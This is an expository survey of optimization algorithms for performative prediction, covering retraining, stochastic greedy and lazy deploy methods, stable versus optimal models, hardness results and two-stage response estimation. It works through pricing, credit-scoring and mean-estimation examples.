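# Optimization algorithms for performative prediction after Perdomo et al. (2020)

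## Models that change their own data, and the two things an algorithm can aim for

Performative prediction is the area of machine learning theory concerned with models whose use changes the data they predict. A bank that scores a loan applicant as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely and so helps make the prediction true. When a navigation service reports that a road is empty, drivers take that road and fill it, making the report false. Both cases violate the usual machine learning assumption that the choice of model doesn't affect the source of the data.

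Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry that predictions can change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He held in 1928 that a forecast published with authority would alter the economy it described. In machine learning, the problem appeared when deployed models went stale and engineers repeatedly retrained them on fresh data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when this retraining continues, and most of the algorithms since then start from their definitions.

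### The basic quantities

A model here is a parameter vector θ, which the learner picks from a set Θ of allowed values. A data point z usually combines a person's features, such as income and open credit lines, with an outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on z. Deploying a model means putting it into use, and the distribution map D assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that results from deploying it. Changing θ without deploying the new model does not change the data.

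D has no memory in this framework. The same model produces the same distribution in January and in June, whatever ran in between. That is a real simplification, since people take time to react (some later work models the delay), but it lets one function carry the whole objective. This is the performative risk, the expected loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ).

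The awkward thing about PR is that θ appears in it twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. The decoupled risk separates the two roles. It is the expected loss of model θ on the data produced by deploying some other model θ′:

R(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ′).

So PR(θ) = R(θ, θ). (Perdomo and colleagues write the arguments in the opposite order.) *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) draws R as a landscape over a square, with the candidate model along one side and the deployed model along the other. Someone who deploys θ′ and collects enough data can work out the loss of every candidate model on those data, which gives a complete slice through the landscape. PR runs along the diagonal, which the slice meets only at (θ′, θ′).

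Three constants describe how well-behaved a problem is. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model moves:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 or "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. When ε = 0, the data distribution does not depend on the model, and the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

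The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss in the parameters. The loss must lie above each of its tangents by at least a parabola:

ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

The smoothness β bounds how fast the gradient of the loss (always with respect to θ) changes, both when the parameters change and when the data do:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

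### Retraining, and where it ends

Perdomo and colleagues turned the engineers' habit into two procedures. In repeated risk minimization the learner deploys θₜ, observes the data, and then deploys the model that fits those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimises R(θ, θₜ).

Repeated gradient descent is the cheaper relative. The learner takes one downhill step of size η on the current data and deploys the result, projecting back into Θ if the step leaves it:

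θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], where z ~ D(θₜ).

If either procedure converges, it converges to a stable model θ_PS, which minimises R(θ, θ_PS) over θ. This means that θ_PS has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Both procedures do settle when ε < γ/β. The argument for repeated risk minimization is short. Take two models θ and θ′ and deploy each. The resulting distributions lie at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so at any fixed model the average gradients on them differ by at most β times that. When the gradient of a γ-strongly convex function changes by some amount, its minimum moves by at most that amount divided by γ. Hence

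‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖,

and if the factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting points closer together, which forces convergence to a single stable model. The factor also sets the speed. At εβ/γ = 0.5, ten deployments cut the distance to θ_PS about a thousandfold. At 0.99 the same reduction can take almost 700.

Perdomo and colleagues' proof that repeated gradient descent converges required a stricter limit on ε than γ/β. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to every ε below γ/β, which is a sharp threshold, provided that the step size is suitable and a stable model lies in the interior of Θ.

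Some regularity in D is essential. Suppose the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and the outcome y is 0 when θ ≥ ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. This is a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, but similar jumps are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that D is discontinuous whenever people act on a cut-off, as physicians do when they treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. No finite ε then exists, so the theorem above does not apply.

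Perdomo et al. (2020) also tested retraining on a credit-scoring simulator. They took 18,357 loan applicants from a public dataset, with ten features each, and let the applicants change three of them (use of credit lines, number of open lines, and number of real estate loans) by −ε times the model's weights on those features. Default labels stayed fixed. The lender refitted a logistic regression after each round. Repeated risk minimization converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε, and gradient descent did the same, but more slowly. Of the values they tried, only ε = 0.01 met the condition ε < γ/β, and none met the stricter condition they had proved for gradient descent, so gradient retraining worked in cases their theorem did not cover. However, the applicants' reactions were simulated with a formula linear in θ, so the experiment is a check on the mathematics and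 is little evidence about real borrowers.

### The part of the gradient that retraining leaves out

A stable model need not be a good one. The other target is the optimal model θ_PO, which has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO minimises PR(θ) = R(θ, θ) over θ.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) draw on game theory to match stable models to Nash equilibria and optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a move, taking into account how the other player will respond.

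The gradient of PR shows exactly what retraining misses. Since PR(θ) = R(θ, θ), the chain rule gives one term for each place where θ appears:

∇PR(θ) = ∇₁R(θ, θ) + ∇₂R(θ, θ).

∇₁ differentiates with respect to the model and holds the data fixed. This is the direct gradient, E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] over D(θ), and one can estimate it by averaging over the data in hand. ∇₂ holds the model in the loss fixed and differentiates with respect to the deployed model. This is the response gradient, the change in loss that comes from the data's reaction. If D(θ) has a density p(z; θ), it equals

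∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ) dz = E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇ log p(z; θ)],

where ∇ acts on θ. Data from one deployment supply samples of z but say nothing about how p would change at another θ. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, built an algorithm on this split, and Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, still start from it. Repeated gradient descent follows the direct gradient alone.

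Both of those papers use pricing as an example, and a shop that sells one good is enough to show the effect. The shop sets a price θ between 0 and 10. Demand z ~ N(10 − θ, 1) falls on average as the price rises, and the loss is minus the revenue, −θz. Then R(θ, θ′) = −θ(10 − θ′). At θ′ = θ, the direct gradient (the derivative in the first argument) is θ − 10, the response gradient (the derivative in the second) is θ, and their sum is 2θ − 10.

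| Price θ | Mean demand | Expected revenue | Direct gradient | Response gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | −8 | 2 | −6 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A minimiser moves against the gradient, so at a price of 8, a seller who follows the direct gradient raises the price, and a seller who follows the full gradient lowers it. Mean demand at 8 is 2 units, which gives revenue of 16. Based on the current data, raising the price to 9 would increase revenue to 18, and lowering it to 7 would reduce revenue to 14. But demand changes with the price. It falls to 1 unit at a price of 9 and rises to 3 at a price of 7, so the actual revenues are 9 and 21.

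A seller who starts at the best price, 5, and retrains with step size 0.5 moves to 7.5, then 8.75, then 9.375, while expected revenue falls from 25 to 18.75, 10.9 and 5.9. Each step would raise expected revenue if demand stayed as it was in the data just collected. The prices converge to the stable price of 10, where mean demand and expected revenue are zero and no other price would do better on the data. Repeated risk minimization reaches 10 in one step from any lower price. Every price has the same expected revenue on data collected at 10, so with a finite sample the next price depends on noise, and a slightly negative average demand would move it to 0.

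(The convergence theorem does not apply here. The loss is linear in θ, so γ = 0. Gradient retraining converges anyway, because a higher price lowers demand and with it the push towards a still higher price.)

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have useful names for what goes on. Take a current model φ and write

PR(θ) = R(θ, φ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(θ, φ)].

The first term is learning, which means doing well in current conditions. The bracket is steering, which means moving the population to where the loss is lower. If the shop cuts its price from 10 to 5, learning contributes nothing because mean demand at 10 is zero, so the whole improvement of 25 comes from steering. Steering customers with lower prices is unobjectionable, but a recommender system that lowers its loss by making its users more predictable also lowers PR. That is a reason to ask what a loss leaves out before minimising PR.

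### How far apart the two targets can be

Perdomo et al. (2020) partly justified retraining by bounding the distance between stable and optimal models. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. When people barely react to the model, ε is small and a stable model is a decent substitute for an optimal one.

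However, the bound may rule nothing out. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a family of problems in which the stable model is the worst one available. In one of these problems, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, and the data always equal 0.75θ. Here β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, which is below the threshold, and retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to the stable model at 0. But PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at the two ends. The distance bound is 1.5, although no model is further than 1 from the stable one. The paper's title refers to the fact that a stable model is optimal for the data it produces, so those data give no sign that another model would do better.

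The same example shows why we can't simply minimise PR instead. The loss is strongly convex but PR is concave, so a downhill method may end at either edge depending on where it starts. In less symmetrical problems, one edge will have a higher PR than the other. PR is convex only under extra conditions on how the data respond.

Stability is also easier to check than optimality. We can test whether a deployed model is stable by collecting data, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does better on those data. This takes only one deployment, up to sampling error. Checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would do on the data its own deployment would produce, and those data do not exist yet. D is unknown, and the only general way to learn about it is to deploy models.

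### Two kinds of cost

Ordinary learning theory counts samples and computation. Performative prediction also requires counting deployments, because a learner can draw many samples from D(θ) while θ is in use but must deploy another model to see another distribution. Farina and Perdomo describe a large social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. If such a platform estimated the slope of PR for a ten-parameter model by nudging each parameter up and then down, a single gradient step would take 20 deployments, a large part of the year's total.

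Papers measure efficiency differently, which makes their rates hard to compare. Izzo and colleagues count deployments and assume that further data from a deployed model is easy to collect, while Hamaguchi and colleagues count samples. An algorithm can need few deployments but very many samples, or the reverse.

In Perdomo and colleagues' first analysis, retraining needs few deployments but very many samples. The fast convergence above assumes that the learner sees D(θₜ) exactly. With finite samples, their guarantee of coming within Δ of the stable model requires a number of samples per round that grows like (1/(εΔ))ᵐ, where m is the dimension of a data point. The credit data have ten features and one outcome, so m = 11, and halving Δ multiplies the samples required per round by 2,048.

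## Stochastic gradient methods that reach a stable model

Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee needs so many samples because the samples drawn at each step must together resemble the whole distribution D(θₜ). Stochastic gradient descent needs only the average gradient, and a single data point gives an unbiased estimate of it, however many dimensions the data have. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used this fact to build two algorithms that differ in how often the learner deploys a model.

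In greedy deploy, the learner draws one data point z from D(θₖ), takes one gradient step, and deploys the result:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖ∇ℓ(z; θₖ).

In lazy deploy, the learner keeps θₖ in use for a whole round. Starting from φ₁ = θₖ, the learner draws n(k) points one at a time from D(θₖ) and takes a step after each,

φⱼ₊₁ = φⱼ − ηₖ,ⱼ∇ℓ(zⱼ; φⱼ),

and then deploys the last φ as θₖ₊₁. The parameters move during the round but the data distribution doesn't, because nobody outside has seen the new parameters. A navigation service that runs greedy deploy changes its travel-time model after every trip, while one that runs lazy deploy watches the traffic for a while first.

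Both convergence theorems assume γ-strong convexity, β-smoothness and ε < γ/β. They also need a limit on the size of the sampled gradients. For z drawn from D(θ′),

E‖∇ℓ(z; θ)‖² ≤ σ² + B²‖θ − G(θ′)‖²,

where G(θ′) is the model that exact retraining on D(θ′) would give. Gradients may therefore be noisy (σ²) and may grow as θ moves away from the best fit, but no faster than linearly.

### Greedy deploy and the curvature that remains

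On fixed data, strong convexity pulls a gradient method towards the minimum with a strength of at least γ times the distance. Greedy deploy is pulled towards θ_PS in the same way, but the pull can be weaker because the data distribution depends on θ. If the learner sampled from D(θ_PS), the average gradient at θ would pull θ towards θ_PS with strength at least γ‖θ − θ_PS‖. The learner actually samples from D(θ), which is at most ε‖θ − θ_PS‖ away from D(θ_PS), so the average gradient differs by at most εβ‖θ − θ_PS‖. In the worst case, that difference points directly away from θ_PS, so a pull of at least (γ − εβ)‖θ − θ_PS‖ remains. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call γ − εβ the effective strong convexity of the problem.

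With step sizes ηₖ = 1/((γ − εβ)k + 8B²/(γ − εβ)), they proved that

E‖θₖ₊₁ − θ_PS‖² ≤ M / ((γ − εβ)²k + 8B²),

where M is the larger of 2σ² and 8B²‖θ₁ − θ_PS‖². The squared error falls like 1/k, as it does for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a strongly convex loss. However, γ − εβ enters squared. At εβ/γ = 0.9, a tenth of the curvature remains, and averaging out the noise takes about 100 times as many samples as it would if people did not react.

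At ε = γ/β nothing remains, and a one-line example shows that the limit is real. Let the data always equal 1 + εθ, and let the loss be −βzθ + (γ/2)θ², with θ any real number. Repeated gradient descent, which uses exact average gradients, then gives

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − η(γ − εβ))θₖ + ηβ.

If ε > γ/β, the multiplier of θₖ exceeds 1 for every positive step size, and the models diverge. If ε = γ/β, each step adds ηβ and no stable model exists. If γ = 0, the loss is convex but not strongly convex, and the models can diverge for any ε > 0. If ε < γ/β, a constant step size of (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²) shrinks the distance to θ_PS by a fixed factor at each step.

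So no larger limit on ε works for every problem, but gradient steps can still converge above the limit on some problems. If the data in this example move the other way, z = 1 − εθ, the multiplier becomes 1 − η(γ + εβ), and small enough steps converge for any ε. The shop whose customers buy less as the price rises is one such case. Exact retraining still fails there once ε > γ/β, because each new model overshoots the stable one by more than the last.

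### Lazy deploy as approximate retraining

Between deployments, lazy deploy runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a fixed distribution. These steps approach G(θₖ) at a rate that depends on the curvature γ but not on ε. With enough steps, θₖ₊₁ ends up close to G(θₖ), so the deployed models approximately follow repeated risk minimization, which converges when ε < γ/β.

The rounds have to lengthen, or the sampling noise of the last round would never shrink. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues let n(k) grow like n₀k^α, for any α > 0 and a large enough n₀. Leaving out lower-order terms, their bound on the expected squared error after k deployments is

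cᵏ‖θ₁ − θ_PS‖² + C/k^α,

where C is a constant and c is slightly above (εβ/γ)². The first term is the progress of repeated risk minimization. The second is the sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the length of the round.

This fixes the price of a given accuracy. Let δ be the target for the expected squared distance to θ_PS (so δ = Δ²). Greedy deploy needs about 1/δ samples and the same number of deployments. For lazy deploy, once the first term is negligible, k^−α = δ gives k = δ^(−1/α) deployments. The samples add up to

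1^α + 2^α + … + k^α ≈ k^(α+1)/(α+1),

which is of order δ^(−(α+1)/α). (The corollary in the paper has an extra factor 1 − ω in the exponent's denominator and describes ω as tending to 1, which would make the sample count explode. The theorem implies that ω should tend to 0.)

If δ = 0.01, α = 2 and we ignore constants, greedy deploy uses 100 samples and 100 deployments, while lazy deploy uses about 1,000 samples and 10 deployments. A larger α reduces both of lazy deploy's exponents but not the first term, so lazy deploy needs roughly as many deployments as exact retraining, however long the rounds are.

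### Estimating a mean that moves

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested both algorithms on a problem simple enough to solve by hand. The learner announces an estimate θ of a mean, which shifts the data to z ~ N(10 + εθ, 0.1²). The loss (z − θ)²/2 has γ = β = 1, so the limit on ε is 1. Exact retraining maps θ to 10 + εθ, so the stable model is 10/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.2, the stable model is 12.5, and one exact retraining from θ = 10 gives 12, which is within 1 of it. With ε = 0.9, the stable model is 100, which is 90 away from the same starting point. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so getting within 1 takes 43 retrainings.

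The same calculation works for the stochastic algorithms, using the step sizes from the theorems and n(k) = k for lazy deploy. The table lists the resources required to bring the average path within 1 of the stable model.

| | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 12.5 | 100 |
| Exact retraining | 1 deployment | 43 deployments |
| Greedy deploy | 19 deployments, 19 samples | 71,200 deployments, 71,200 samples |
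| Lazy deploy | 5 deployments, 15 samples | 60 deployments, 1,830 samples |

Greedy deploy needs so many samples more because of its step sizes than because it deploys after every sample. At ε = 0.9 the theorem prescribes steps that start at about 1/80 and then shrink. These data are almost noiseless, so a learner that announced the latest data point each time (a constant step of 1) would reach the same target in about 43 samples. But a step of 1 would be far too large for noisy data, and the theorem must also hold for those.

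When reactions are weak, the order reverses at higher accuracy. After 50,000 samples at ε = 0.2, greedy deploy is typically off by about 0.001 and lazy deploy by about 0.006, because greedy deploy in effect averages over the whole history and lazy deploy over little more than the last round. At ε = 0.9, greedy deploy is still off by 1.4 after 50,000 samples, and lazy deploy by about 0.01. In the paper's simulations, averaged over 30 runs, greedy deploy also did better when ε was small and lazy deploy when it was large. Lazy deploy progressed faster at first with a smaller α, but a larger α did better in the long run with far fewer deployments.

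### The credit simulator

The second test used Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulator. Applicants change their features to get a lower predicted risk of default, choosing the change that maximizes their gain minus a quadratic cost. A larger ε means a lower cost. The lender's logistic regression includes a quadratic penalty and has γ = 0.054 and β = 4.72, so γ/β is about 0.01. In this version the lender sees one randomly drawn person at a time. No formula gives the stable model, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found it by retraining on the full population until the model stopped changing.

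At ε = 0.001, where the guarantee holds, greedy deploy did better than lazy deploy. At ε = 100, nearly 9,000 times the guarantee's limit, lazy deploy did much better, and increasing α made it faster and reduced the number of deployments. At that ε, γ − εβ is negative, so the formula for greedy deploy's step size is meaningless. Both algorithms used the same step-size constants, including a factor of 100 found by trial. The result is therefore good evidence that lazy deploy can work far outside the theorem's conditions, but weaker evidence about how well greedy deploy could do with step sizes chosen for it.

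### A bias that fades near the solution

*Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, 2020) gives a more general reason why such methods work. If the learner could sample from D(θ_PS), the fixed distribution at the stable model, finding θ_PS would be an ordinary optimisation problem. Because θ_PS is unknown, the learner samples from D(θ) instead, which gives biased estimates of the gradients under D(θ_PS). The bias is at most εβ‖θ − θ_PS‖, so it shrinks to zero as θ approaches θ_PS.

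When no constraint or penalty interferes, strong convexity gives the wanted gradient a norm of at least γ‖θ − θ_PS‖, so the norm of the bias is at most ρ = εβ/γ times the norm of the wanted gradient. The two gradients then differ in direction by at most 30 degrees at ρ = 0.5 and 64 degrees at ρ = 0.9. The angle is below 90 degrees whenever ρ < 1, so a small enough step reduces the loss on the fixed distribution.

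This argument hardly depends on the algorithm. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao applied it to proximal point, clipped gradient and dual averaging methods, and to accelerated ones under a stricter limit on ρ. For stochastic gradient descent with one sample per deployment, they also found step sizes that get rid of a bad starting point much sooner. The number of samples is of order

(κ/(1 − ρ) + (ρ/(1 − ρ))²) log(‖θ₁ − θ_PS‖²/δ) + σ²/((γ − εβ)²δ),

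where κ is the loss's smoothness in θ divided by γ. The starting distance now appears only inside a logarithm. In the mean-estimation example with ε = 0.9 and δ = 1, this comes to about 820 samples, ignoring constants, instead of 71,200.

They also showed that a learner can keep this sample efficiency with only logarithmically many deployments. A likely reason is that if each round of lazy deploy is longer than the last by a constant factor, the sampling error falls geometrically and the last few rounds contain most of the samples.

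In one of their experiments, a simulated classification problem with strategic applicants, exact retraining oscillated wildly, but the proximal point method settled at the stable model for a range of penalties. This method penalises each new model for its distance from the old one. They had no theorem for this result and it remains unexplained, but the overshooting example above at least shows how smaller moves can make retraining converge.

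### Past the threshold

Could a cleverer algorithm find stable models whenever ρ > 1? Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in general this is as hard as computing Nash equilibria in games, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. (The technical term is PPAD-complete.)

The proof starts with a continuous map T from Θ to itself for which finding a point with T(θ) = θ is hard. Suppose that every data point after deploying θ equals (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), and let the loss be half the squared distance between the model and the data. Retraining returns that data point, so a model is stable only if T(θ) = θ. If T moves by at most K per unit change in θ, then ρ is at most 1 + λK, and a small λ brings this bound as close to 1 as desired. However, the learner must find the stable model more accurately as λ shrinks.

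The result holds even when the data shift linearly, as in the mean-estimation example, if θ has many dimensions and must stay inside a box. (Without the box, finding a stable model would only require solving a system of linear equations.) At a target accuracy of 0.001, the problem is already hard at ρ ≈ 1.07. A learner who sees only the results of exact retraining may also need a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the dimension. But efficient algorithms do exist when ρ exceeds 1 by an amount on the order of the fourth power of the target accuracy.

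Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoided the hardness by seeking a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. For each person, the institution draws a model at random from a fixed list. The mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the pooled data that the mixture produces.

Their theorem concerns regret, the total loss of a sequence of models minus the loss of the best single model in hindsight. If an online algorithm has regret Regret_T over T rounds, then the uniform mixture of its T models is stable to within Regret_T/T, on average over the samples. This holds for any distribution map D, even a discontinuous one, because regret bounds already hold against an adversary who picks each loss after seeing the current model, and a population that reacts to the model is no worse than such an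 adversary.

Greedy deploy is one of these online algorithms. The mixture of its models has a stability gap of order 1/√T for convex losses with bounded gradients on a bounded Θ, and (log T)/T for strongly convex ones. These rates hold for any ε. Farina and Perdomo left lazy deploy as an open question. The same argument covers several learners that share a population, and populations that react to earlier models as well as the current one. In the second case, the guarantee is about the sequence of models that the learner deployed.

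The earlier toy example with no stable model, where the outcome is 0 when θ ≥ ½ and 1 otherwise, shows what a mixture can achieve. A learner who starts from θ = 1 and retrains on all past data, not just the latest, next deploys 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. The pooled outcomes are half zeros and half ones, for which ½ is the best prediction, and the models approach ½. No single model is stable, because refitting it to its own data would change it completely, so the learner has to keep randomising.

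At a 1/√T rate, reaching a gap of 0.01 also takes about 10,000 deployments. In a paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo reduced the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/Δ), where d is the number of parameters and Δ is the gap. Ignoring constants, that is about 46 deployments for ten parameters and the same gap. The learner deploys a model, averages the gradients of many samples, uses the average to rule out part of the remaining search region, and repeats. It then computes the mixture weights from the recorded gradients, without further deployments. When the target gap is small, no algorithm can do much better on every problem.

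If ρ ≤ 1 and the loss meets the usual conditions, the average of the models in this mixture is itself a stable model, up to the same gap. This includes ρ = 1, where no earlier method had a finite-sample guarantee. (The runaway example at ε = γ/β is no contradiction, because its Θ is unbounded.)

### When the data also drift for other reasons

All these results assume that the learner's models cause every change in the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) instead draws a share wₜ of the data in round t from an outside distribution Pₜ that doesn't depend on the model, and the rest from D(θₜ). The outside share dilutes people's reactions to the model, so retraining works at larger sensitivities, ε < γ/((1 − w)β), where w is the smallest outside share in any round. If at least half the data in every round come from outside, the limit on ε at least doubles. But the stable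 model now changes from round to round, so the learner has to track it.

Lee and Zrnic measured the total extra loss compared with deploying each round's stable model. For lazy deploy, their bound grows with the total distance the stable model moves, plus a sampling term that stays bounded if n(k) grows faster than k². Their bound for greedy deploy is weaker. It guarantees that the average extra loss goes to zero only if the stable model's movement per round shrinks faster than 1/t, whereas any power of 1/t is enough for lazy deploy. They don't know whether this gap is real or a weakness of the proof. A plausible cause is that greedy deploy's step sizes shrink like 1/t, so it follows late moves slowly, while lazy deploy returns to large steps at the start of each round.

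Exact retraining and lazy deploy were tested on credit data from 30,000 people, with simulated reactions to the model. When the outside distribution jumped at random every round, both methods did better the faster its share of the data faded. When it stayed fixed, both did better the larger its share, and best when nobody reacted to the model.

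## Minimising the performative risk by first estimating the population's response

The earlier example in which the stable model is the worst one available belongs to a family built by Miller and colleagues, in which the data always equal εθ and the loss is −βθ·z + (γ/2)‖θ‖². Substituting z = εθ gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ‖².

For any ε other than γ/β, the only stable model is θ = 0. It is also optimal while ε is below γ/(2β). Above that value the bracket is negative and θ = 0 is the worst model, but retraining still converges to it until ε reaches γ/β. The gap between its risk and the optimal risk grows without limit as Θ gets larger. With γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, the gap is 25 if Θ contains every model with ‖θ‖ ≤ 10, and 2,500 if the limit on ‖θ‖ is 100.

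Perdomo et al. (2020) bound the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ. In this family, L is β times the largest ‖θ‖ in Θ. When ε exceeds γ/(2β), the bound is therefore larger than the distance from 0 to any model in Θ and rules out none of them.

### When the performative risk is convex

If PR is convex, a descent method can't get stuck at a bad stationary point, so minimising PR directly is reasonable. But a convex loss doesn't guarantee that PR is convex, as the examples above show, and neither does convexity of R in each argument separately. For example, −θθ′ is linear in each argument, but setting θ′ = θ gives −θ², which is concave.

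Miller and colleagues' main condition, mixture dominance, requires the loss of any fixed model θ₀ on the data produced by deploying θ, written R(θ₀, θ), to be convex in θ. If we deploy the average of two models θ and θ′, the loss of θ₀ on the resulting data must therefore be no greater than the average of its losses on the data from deploying θ and θ′ separately, and likewise for weighted averages. The condition holds for binary outcomes whose probability is linear in θ, whatever the loss, and for location families if the loss is convex in the data.

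Under mixture dominance, the curvature of PR is at least γ − 2εβ. The reason is easiest to see when R has second derivatives, because the curvature of R(θ, θ) then has three parts:

- The curvature in the first argument is at least γ.
- The curvature in the second argument is at least zero, by mixture dominance.
- The cross term, which counts twice, measures how fast the direct gradient changes with the deployed model. A unit change in the deployed model moves the data by at most ε and the gradient by at most εβ, so this part subtracts at most 2εβ.

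PR is therefore convex when ε ≤ γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. The family of examples above satisfies mixture dominance, and its PR stops being convex at exactly this point, so the limit can't be raised in general. The limit is looser when a share w of the data comes from an outside source that doesn't react to the model, as in Lee and Zrnic's setting. The guaranteed curvature is then γ − 2(1 − w)εβ.

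Many problems are more convex than this worst case. In the shop example, γ = 0 and εβ = 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the curvature is at least −2. The actual curvature is +2, because demand falls as the price rises, which makes the cross term positive.

For location families, PR can be convex however strong the response. Here PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z₀ + μθ; θ)], and when θ moves along a straight line, so does the pair (z₀ + μθ, θ). If the loss is convex in the data and the parameters jointly, PR must then be convex for any μ. Miller and colleagues prove a version that also covers scale families, in which θ stretches the data as well as shifting them. With one parameter and one-dimensional data that shift by εθ, the guaranteed curvature is

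γ − 2εβ + γ_z ε²,

where γ_z is the strong convexity of the loss in the data. The harmful term grows like ε and the helpful one like ε², and the sum is never negative if β² ≤ γγ_z.

The moving-mean problem from the last section meets this condition. Suppose ε = 2, so that announcing θ moves the mean to 10 + 2θ. Announcing −10 moves the mean to −10, so −10 is both stable and optimal. Retraining repeatedly from −9 gives −8, −6, −2, 6 and so on, moving further from −10 each time. But PR is (10 + θ)²/2 plus a constant, which is a parabola with its minimum at −10.

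Even with convexity, however, the stable and optimal announcements can differ. Suppose instead that announcing θ leaves the mean at 10 but makes the standard deviation equal to θ. The stable announcement is 10, with a risk of 50. The optimal one is 5, with a risk of 25, because the reduction in spread outweighs the added bias.

*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) gives another case where PR is convex, outside the location-scale families. One class is desirable, such as loan approval, and only people in the other class shift their features. PR is then convex for any strength of response, provided that the shift is linear in θ and makes classification harder.

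### Searching with measured losses alone

Even when PR is convex, the learner can't compute its gradient, because the response gradient depends on the unknown D. Derivative-free methods avoid the problem by using only measured losses. The version that Miller and colleagues tested comes from Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*. The learner picks a random direction u of length 1, deploys the perturbed model θ + ru for some small radius r, measures the average loss there, and uses

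(d/r) · PR(θ + ru) · u

as an estimate of the gradient, where d is the number of parameters. On average this equals the gradient of a smoothed PR, in which the value at each θ is replaced by the average over a ball of radius r around it.

A single measurement reveals little about the slope. In the shop example, with a price of 8 and r = 1, half the time the seller tries 9 and measures a loss of −9, which gives an estimate of −9. Otherwise the seller tries 7 and measures −21, which gives an estimate of 21 because u = −1. The average is 6, the correct gradient, but an estimate of −9 would move the price in the wrong direction. Reducing r to 0.1 gives estimates of −153.9 and 165.9, which also average 6 but are far noisier.

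Because of this noise, derivative-free methods need about d²/Δ² samples to bring PR within Δ of its minimum. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this rate is the best possible for strongly convex and smooth functions in general. For quadratic functions, about d²/Δ samples are enough. The estimate is then unbiased at any radius, as in the shop example, so the learner can keep r large and the noise low.

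### The two-stage algorithm

A derivative-free method treats PR as a black box, although the learner knows the loss function and lacks only the population's response. Miller and colleagues' two-stage algorithm estimates that response, then minimises the resulting estimate of PR offline. It assumes a location family, z = z₀ + μθ, with an unknown matrix μ.

In the first stage, the learner deploys n random models θᵢ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and observes one data point zᵢ from each. Least squares then gives an estimate of the response:

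μ̂ = the μ that minimises Σ‖zᵢ − μθᵢ‖².

The learner next deploys θ = 0 and collects n more points. Since μθ = 0 for this model, these points are base data, unaffected by the population's response.

In the second stage, the learner simulates the data that any model θ would produce by adding μ̂θ to each base point, and chooses the model with the lowest simulated risk:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(zⱼ + μ̂θ; θ), summed over the base points.

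Here θ appears in both the loss and the data, so the minimisation takes the response into account. It uses no further deployments.

The error in μ̂ falls like √((d + m)/n), where m is the dimension of a data point. The excess risk falls faster, like (d + m)/n, because PR is nearly flat around its minimum. In the shop example, where the true μ is −1, a seller who knows the base demand of 10 but estimates μ as −0.9 sets a price of 5.56 instead of 5. Revenue is then 0.31 below its maximum of 25. Halving the error in μ̂ cuts this loss to 0.07, about a quarter of its previous size.

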